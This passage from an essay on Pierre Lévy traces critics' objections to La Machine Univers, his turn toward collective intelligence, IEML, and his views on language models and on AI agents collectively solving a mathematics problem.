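Annie Bireaud thinks this argument refutes itself. The executioner, too, saw himself as performing an operation, and historians made it the beginning of parliamentary government. By the same reasoning, only a historian could decide that computerization marks the end of history, in which case history hasn't ended. She also objects to defining a culture by its means of communication alone, without its beliefs, social relations and methods of production. She says Lévy's era of writing is really the era of the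 West, whereas the historian Fernand Braudel found three civilizations around the Mediterranean alone. She also asks why writing should mark a new era when agriculture and printing do not.

Bireaud adds that Lévy's idea of history is old-fashioned and that he cites none of the newer French historians. This is odd, because Lévy told Peters that the *Annales* school, to which Braudel belonged, had strongly influenced him as a student.

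Lévy answered that people produce time socially, with calendars, clocks and writing. Time is circular in oral societies and linear in literate ones, while computers break it into points or short segments, because people want knowledge they can use immediately. He conceded that the older kinds of time continue, because people still tell stories and read books. He said that "post-history" meant only the end of a certain rhythm, not the end of the human adventure, and that perhaps he hadn't gone into the question deeply enough. This answers Bireaud's paradox, but a change of rhythm is much less than the "radical alteration" of historical existence that Lévy had announced in the book.

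### Calculation over language

Lévy states his main thesis on page 213, that general computerization reverses the subordination of calculation to language. People used to decide in words what was worth calculating and what the result meant. Now calculation dominates, and what no one can formalize counts for less and less. He writes that languages divide people and alphabets divide them less, but data-processing systems bring them together "absolutely", because the same programs run everywhere.

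Much of his evidence comes from the arts. Western composers had long been moving towards a code, first with notation and then with serial music, which orders notes by formal rules. The digital synthesizer completes this development. A traditional instrument belongs to a culture, but a synthesizer can imitate any instrument and make sounds that none has made before, so sound becomes a problem of physics. Lévy says that serial music is a better guide than jazz to where the culture is going. Mœglin asked him how he knew. Far more people listen to jazz, and Lévy used statistics elsewhere in the book when they suited him. Lévy admitted that the choice had been "practical" for his demonstration and added that one notices what is changing, but a historian who looks only for change in one direction will certainly find it.

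François Poulle, who writes about film, agrees that people are moving away from natural language as the only vehicle of thought, but he doubts that calculation is the cause. Photography and cinema began the process long before the computer, and it took decades of dealings between film-makers and audiences before people knew how to read moving images. He also notes that Lévy discusses computer-generated images but ignores digital photographs of real things. His own word processor did give him some sympathy for Lévy's worry. He had to follow a fixed chain of steps to use it, and this obligation seemed to him like gravitation, a law that nobody had made.

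### Turing's machine and the living body

Lévy's treatment of Turing shows best what he thinks calculation can and can't do. A Turing machine manipulates signs without regard to their meaning, and a universal one can imitate any other Turing machine. Lévy infers that the universal machine "has a vocation to embrace the whole". People who use such machines, he writes, reach a layer beneath every culture, which has no flesh and no memory but is infinitely effective. He calls this layer the universe of calculation, in which human beings become objects for prediction like any others.

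Robert Panico, who worked in computing, found these chapters fascinating and a little frightening. He complains that Lévy gives a single short sentence to the many tasks that a Turing machine can't perform, although Turing devised the machine to prove that such tasks exist. The best-known is determining whether a program will ever stop. If a program could do this for every program and every input, one could write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the first to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, the second program runs forever; otherwise, it stops. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly if it didn't stop, so the first program can't exist. Panico thinks Lévy sometimes confuses the universe of what is calculable with the universe.

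Lévy turns to the limits of calculation in a later chapter on life. He asks whether the being of living things rests on computation and answers "resolutely: no". He argues that a formal system is a closed game with symbols and can't refer to an object by itself, so someone has to interpret it. A living thing can't be separated from its body, its history and its surroundings, and a machine that represented it completely would have to represent the universe, including the machine itself. He concludes that there is "no meaning without incarnation". Panico hears an echo of Christian doctrine in this sentence. Lévy accepted that it had a mystical "resonance" but not that it was a reference. He also denied that the early chapters had praised calculation. He said he had collected as many effects of computers as he could to show that computers redefine activities such as composing and designing,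 rather than merely speeding them up.

The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. Turing's theorem doesn't show that living things can do more than machines, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem in general either. According to Havelange, Dupuy even inferred that what a machine can generate goes beyond the mechanical, since no mechanical procedure can foresee it. Lévy's "no" must therefore rest on his claim about bodies and meaning. In 1987 he looks for meaning mainly in the individual living being, unlike the later Wittgenstein, who found it in what people do together.

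Claude Meyer presses him on artificial intelligence. He shares Lévy's dislike of the view that the mind is an information-processing system, but thinks Lévy should have given readers the means to dispute it. The book has too little on how programs represent knowledge and reason with it, and nothing on how researchers around 1960 turned the computer from a calculator into a machine for symbols. Meyer himself stresses tacit knowledge, such as the judgements that experts make without being able to give their grounds. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from a human specialist, couldn't use such knowledge until someone had spelled it out. (Later systems that learn from data don't have this particular limit.)

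Asked whether machines would ever think, Lévy said they never would, because thought is inseparable from a body that lives, feels, breathes and suffers. He said he didn't know what "intelligence" was and had lost interest in the question. By then he was building expert systems himself and had recorded five cases in detail. The specialists he observed mixed very different ways of thinking, rather than deducing or inducing as philosophers describe. He had to recode what they knew before a program could use it, so he saw no reason to regard the program as a model of their minds. He was interested instead in its ability to pass practical know-how on to other people, which had previously required apprenticeship.

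### Who calculates, and for whom

Near the end of the book, Lévy writes that whatever can be done will be done sooner or later. In his view, citizens who debated technology democratically could choose the manner but not the goal. They could still give the transformation a meaning and turn technical necessity into a "cultural project".

Mœglin thinks this fatalism results from leaving society out. He sorted the references to people in the first chapter, which surveys the computerization of society. The most common were to an indefinite "one" or "we" and to the human species. References to people with a definite occupation were the rarest, and even these were just to "teachers" or "researchers". Social classes don't appear, and Lévy never mentions IBM in the whole book. Lévy cites Chinese computers that meet the market standard as evidence that calculation is universal, but Mœglin sees them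 as evidence of a world market. In his view, Western calculation looks neutral because the West spread it, and neutrality was not the reason it spread. He says everything may be calculable, provided one knows who is calculating and for whom.

Lévy expected the children of the twenty-first century to be at ease with algorithms and rules of inference. Bautier also asks which children this would be true of. He argues that those from working-class families would have more trouble acquiring such habits of thought, and that many people would use computers without ever needing these habits.

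Lévy was aware of all this. In "Être et calcul" he had written that the spread of the calculable must be connected with that of the market economy. In 1987, when Jean-Pierre Durand complained that his history of calculation unrolled "like a long ribbon above our heads", Lévy replied that he was looking for the "mysterious factory" that produces concrete facts. At the round table he readily agreed that databases served armies and financial groups, but when Bireaud asked whether his next book would deal with such matters, he said no, because he found them "a bit trivial".

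### Towards Latour

On the larger issue, the critics found that Lévy had already changed his mind. In the previous two years he had discovered the work of Bruno Latour, who studied how scientists and engineers win allies for their claims and devices. Latour belonged to Serres's circle, as Lévy told Peters, so the discovery came rather late. Lévy now believed that technology is wholly part of culture, not an autonomous sphere, and that people interpret, divert and capture machines much as they do words and images.

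Lévy no longer thought that computing had a meaning of its own. Technologies get their meaning from the people who use them, he said, and new connections between technologies produce effects that nobody planned. For example, adding a laser printer to a computer with a word-processing program turns it into a small publishing house. His view is close to the later Wittgenstein's view of words, though he credited Latour.

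Lévy rewrote the history accordingly in an article, probably "L'invention de l'ordinateur" (1989), where he described the computer as the work of tinkerers who didn't know what they were inventing. He called this account the absolute opposite of the slow and almost necessary rise of calculation in *La Machine Univers*. He now thought the book contained a paradox, because as a philosopher he had maintained that the world is unpredictable and brings forth new things, but as a historian he had written as if the outcome were nearly fixed. He blamed "Parisian structuralism" and named among his inspirations Michel Foucault's idea that hidden structures govern the thought of an age.

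Lévy's position on the sharp break is less clear. In his preface to Mœglin's volume, Bernard Miège reports that Lévy had moved away even from the idea that computing interrupts the long evolution of techniques for recording and displaying information, which was Bautier's main point. At the round table, Lévy said instead that he had never meant a break in the strict sense, since he had traced computing back to the Greeks, but he still spoke of a new kind of human being and a new social rhythm. He also still saw the dream of a single point of view on everything as one possible meaning of the computer, though no longer the ultimate one.

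## Collective intelligence as an alternative to the autonomous machine

After Lévy gave up the idea that computing has a meaning of its own, he proposed that people use it for collective intelligence. The term usually refers to a capacity of human groups, but in 2015 he described it to Peters as a scientific, technical and political project to make people smarter with computers, instead of trying to make computers smarter than people. He called it "the opposite of artificial intelligence", but not of individual intelligence.

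People have had the capacity for collective intelligence for as long as they have had language. The project of collective intelligence needs computers, and only the project can be the opposite of artificial intelligence. Even so, the two differ more in their aims than in their technology. In Montreal, for instance, Lévy worked with specialists in youth protection on an expert system to help them pass their knowledge on to novices. An AI researcher might judge such a program by whether it handles cases as well as a specialist. By Lévy's definition, it succeeds if the novices who use it handle cases better. One program could pass both tests, so "opposite" is a strong word for a disagreement about which test matters.

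### From expert systems to Maimonides

Lévy says he discovered the idea of collective intelligence gradually. In the late 1980s he spent two years in Montreal as a visiting professor, where he got to know hypertext, which lets readers follow links in any order. In *Les technologies de l'intelligence* (1990) he predicted that computer networks and hypertext would merge, as they soon did on the Web. He also introduced the "cognitive ecosystem", which emerges from a mixture of biological capacities, cultural forms, social networks and intellectual technologies. In *La sphère sémantique*, Lévy writes that this concept was already very close to what he named collective intelligence in 1994.

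Through his work on expert systems, Lévy had come to see such programs as a way to share human knowledge. The "knowledge trees" of 1992 applied this idea to whole communities. Serres had recruited him for a French government mission on open and distance learning, whose tasks included recognizing skills people had learned outside school. Lévy and his colleague Michel Authier designed software that mapped a community's skills from the paths its members had actually followed in learning them, rather than from the fixed order in which a school teaches subjects. Each community therefore had a different tree, which changed when people joined or left. Members could see what the group knew and where they fitted in. The government turned the proposal down, and the two men developed it in a private company.

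Lévy told Peters that "the moment" the concept crystallized came in 1993, when he studied *The Guide for the Perplexed* by the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. Maimonides belonged to a tradition that began with a puzzling remark by Aristotle, who held that the individual mind receives ideas somewhat as the senses receive impressions, under the effect of an "active intellect" separate from the body. Medieval Muslim, Jewish and Christian philosophers placed this active intellect at the lower end of a series of heavens between God and humanity. In their account, it contained all human knowledge and sent it downwards, and each person received only a small part.

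Lévy kept the idea that human knowledge forms a living whole which no individual possesses, but in his version the whole emerges from below, from what a multitude of people know, and computer networks make it accessible to all of them. This change creates a problem that he doesn't mention to Peters. Knowledge from one divine source presumably fits together, but there is no such guarantee when it comes from millions of people who speak different languages and classify things differently. Much of Lévy's later work deals with this problem.

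### The evidence for CREA's influence

None of these steps took place at CREA. Lévy mentioned Dupuy's group when Peters asked about his education, but not when Peters asked where collective intelligence came from. His answer to that second question began with *La Machine Univers*, published soon after his time at the centre, but the only teacher he connected with the book was Serres. His critics suggest other sources. Weygand (2005), in *La fin du Politique*, thinks Lévy mainly combined old hopes about computers with the "noosphere" of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that human thought was forming a layer around the Earth. Weygand adds that the concept can be traced back to the engineer Douglas Engelbart's work in 1957.

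In form, however, Lévy's idea is a kind of self-organization, because he describes collective thought as rising from below. He uses the term in *La sphère sémantique*, where he describes the cognitive ecology of 1990 as a "self-organized emergence". The same book has a section on the "autopoiesis" (Varela and Maturana's word for the self-production of living things) of collective intelligence. In a bibliography of 2003, Lévy credits von Foerster's circle with joining self-organization to cognition, the connection that collective intelligence requires.

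Lévy's reversal of Maimonides also resembles Dupuy's question about how a society can be the source of its own unity, except that Lévy asks it about knowledge. He doesn't draw this parallel and may never have thought of it.

Lévy's 2023 definition of intelligence also echoes cybernetics. An intelligent entity, he wrote, has goals of its own and must keep itself within certain limits, as Ashby's homeostat did. It needs some autonomy, but if it were completely independent of its surroundings, it would have no problems to solve and no use for intelligence. This resembles von Foerster's argument that a self-organizing system makes sense only in contact with an environment.

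All this is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Lévy got the idea at CREA. He had already met self-organization in the books of Morin, Prigogine and Stengers, and Morin had introduced him to constructivist theories of knowledge, which hold that people construct what they know rather than find it ready-made. The description of 1990 in terms of self-organization dates from 2011. The bibliography records what he thought von Foerster's circle had achieved, which isn't necessarily what he took from it.

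CREA's influence is easier to document in what Lévy rejected. The cognitive science he met there made him doubt that mechanisms could reproduce lived experience or the meaning of language, and this doubt led to the tension between language and calculation in his first book. He says the question of whether human language is calculable underlay everything he wrote afterwards. So the centre probably did more to acquaint him with the ambition to build an autonomous machine, which he came to oppose, than to give him the idea of collective intelligence.

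### Language models as collective memory

Language models made Lévy's position harder to hold, because machines could now converse about almost anything. He replies that they owe this ability to human beings. In *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), he asks how a program that calculates the probability of the next word can produce sensible text, and begins with what a person does on hearing "I paint the small room blue". The listener matches the sounds to concepts and works out the grammar, with "paint" at the root of the sentence. "Blue" is a choice among the colours, and "small" makes sense only in relation to words such as "big" or "narrow". The listener also imagines someone speaking and, usually, a real room.

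A model has only signs, in the form of strings of ones and zeros. But people wrote its training texts to mean something, so the patterns among the signs reflect the meanings. With enough text and computing power, a model can capture these patterns and generate new text that follows them, and the reader supplies the concepts, the speaker and the setting. Lévy adds that models also depend on the people who sort the data, build specialized databases and correct the answers. He concludes that an autonomous AI which surpasses human intelligence is a fiction. In *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (January 2026), he describes a model as a statistical compression of digital memory, through which living people can use what earlier people knew. He wants teachers to use models in class discussions, for example to organize the students' ideas into a document that the students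 then criticize and improve together.

This continues what Lévy wrote before ChatGPT. In *La pyramide algorithmique* (2017), he called digital technology a medium, like writing or print, but one that transforms symbols automatically. He has since become readier to treat the medium as a partner. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition* (May 2026), he proposes the term "artificial person" for a model that has adapted to one user through their conversations. Such a model uses "I", retains earlier exchanges, and can help its user examine how their thinking has developed. He calls it "singular without being autonomous". He very much doubts that it has an inner life or a will, but suspends judgement because nobody can check, whereas in the late 1980s he said flatly that machines would never think.

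Lévy is right that models depend on human work, but this doesn't prove that they lack autonomy. He begins the January 2026 text by saying that people receive their languages, knowledge and skills from earlier generations. If people can learn nearly everything from others and still be autonomous, then learning from people can't be what makes models lack autonomy. His argument therefore needs his other claim, that models have no consciousness, purposes or emotions, but he now suspends judgement about consciousness, among other things.

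### Adding symbols to neural networks

Lévy also thinks that neural models are incomplete. In *Towards Reasonable Agents* (November 2023), he wrote that they could initially only recognize and generate sensory forms, and he asked how to give them the ability to encode and decode symbols. He compared this step to the stage of human evolution when biological neural networks became able to handle symbolic systems. His comparison differs from McCulloch's view that a few nerve cells could carry out logical operations. Lévy regards symbols as social in origin. On his account, a brain can recognize a predator without symbols, but it must learn a language from other people before it can reflect on its concepts and combine them at will.

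Lévy's own contribution is IEML, the Information Economy MetaLanguage, which he invented with the help of a team of engineers while he held a research chair in Ottawa from 2002 to 2016. The forms of the English words "hill" and "mountain" don't show how their meanings are related. In IEML, relations of meaning follow from how expressions are built, so a program can calculate them. By late 2023 the dictionary had about three thousand words, and Lévy planned to add sentences that are true by definition, such as "A mountain is bigger than a hill". A neural model would translate between IEML and ordinary language, so users wouldn't have to learn it. Communities that classify their data in incompatible ways could then connect their systems, which is how Lévy proposes to fit together knowledge from below. Software agents that shared the language could also exchange models of the situations they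 deal with. Lévy knows that a universal code for meaning sounds totalitarian, but he replies that the pixel, a universal code for images, has not made pictures more alike. The analogy is limited, because a pixel records a colour without classifying what the picture shows, whereas the people who write a dictionary have to decide which concepts belong together.

The reasons for adding IEML have changed since 2023, when Lévy wanted to teach models the meaning of words and phrases so that they would do more than calculate probabilities. In May 2026 he credits the artificial person with mastering grammar and the sets of alternatives from which speakers choose their words, and even with easily working out what a pronoun refers to. Models have acquired these abilities without IEML. Lévy made a better argument in his keynote speech of May 2024, that symbolic models represent knowledge explicitly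 and so make results easier to explain. This is a good reason for combining neural networks with some formal language, but not necessarily with IEML.

### Spontaneous order

Weygand objects that an intelligence that rises from below, with nobody in charge, looks much like a market. His targets are *World philosophie* (2000) and *Cyberdémocratie* (2002), in which Lévy extended collective intelligence to politics. Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that people who follow their own interests produce a prosperity that no ruler could plan, which leaves politics with little to do. Weygand finds the same reasoning in Lévy, who wrote that individual interest tends in the long run to maximize social cooperation, and that *Homo economicus* is a moral portrait of the society people are now entering. Loveluck, in *Internet, une société contre l'État*, similarly connects the internet's ideal of self-organization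 with the liberal tradition in a broad sense. He sees behind this ideal a fear that whoever centralizes a group's power will usurp it.

Lévy had already replied in passages of *Cyberdémocratie* that Weygand quotes at length. He argued that the internet gives citizens a new public sphere in which to debate and organize. He expected economic globalization to lead to a democratic world law that would regulate it. He also thought people could pursue civic ends through a transparent online market, where each purchase counts as a vote.

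Weygand answers with a dilemma. If individual purchases add up to the best outcome by themselves, public debate is useless when it reaches the same outcome and harmful when it reaches another. If people instead have to work out the common good by debating it, they must be able to impose their decision on the market, and politics is not the same thing as economics. Lévy's arguments fit both positions, since a world law would restrain the market from outside while voting by purchase leaves decisions to it. (Voting by purchase also gives the rich more votes.) Weygand accepts that engineers who work together online can form a collective intelligence, but he points out that they already understand the problem they share. The same tools wouldn't give strangers a common understanding of how to live together.

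The knowledge trees suggest a better reply than any of these. Smith's buyers and sellers don't need to see the order they produce, whereas the purpose of a knowledge tree was to show a community what it knew so that its members could act on it. In 2023 Lévy described collective intelligence as a cycle of deliberation, decision, action and observation, with a shared memory at its centre. He complained that people often overlook deliberation, which includes working out what the group's problem is, and that social media don't support it well enough. This version of collective intelligence is still self-organizing, because the group governs itself, but it no longer relies on an invisible hand. It incorporates Weygand's point that people must debate the common good, but leaves open how they would enforce a decision against those who profit from ignoring it.

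### Collectives of machines

Lévy's contrast between human groups and the autonomous machine assumes that the group is made up of people. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The *Live Science* article "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A group this large that solves a problem together fits most descriptions of collective intelligence, except that its members aren't people.

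Lévy doesn't appear to have answered this. On 1 December 2026, the newest post on his English-language blog was *Reading the Present*, dated 25 August. In it he lists "autonomous software agents" among the things AI now offers everyone, which fits poorly with his description of autonomous AI as a fiction. He also expects robotic agents to control the technical environment, but he doesn't discuss what agents might achieve together. The agents he imagined in 2023 could understand one another through IEML, but their purpose was to help human communities share knowledge.

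His view implies that the proof is still a product of human collective intelligence. The agents' models compress what generations of mathematicians wrote, and mathematicians posed the problem. The second point matters to Lévy because in 2023 he defined intelligence as above all the ability to construct problems, and only then to solve them. The dispute over credit also partly fits his view. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

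But Lévy's 2023 definition also allows a society or an ecosystem to count as intelligent, provided it has some autonomy and goals of its own. Whether a group of agents qualifies depends on how the agents behave, even if humans produced their training data. If the agents came to choose their own problems, Lévy would have to call the group intelligent or change his definition.

Self-organization gives Lévy no reason to prefer a group of people to a group of machines either, because von Foerster's measure of order applies to magnets as well as to brains. Lévy's reason is ethical. In *La sphère sémantique* he writes that the best use of digital technology is to serve human development, and he calls this, after Pascal, a reason of the heart. By that standard, the value of the 88 hours of computation depends on what people learn from the proof.
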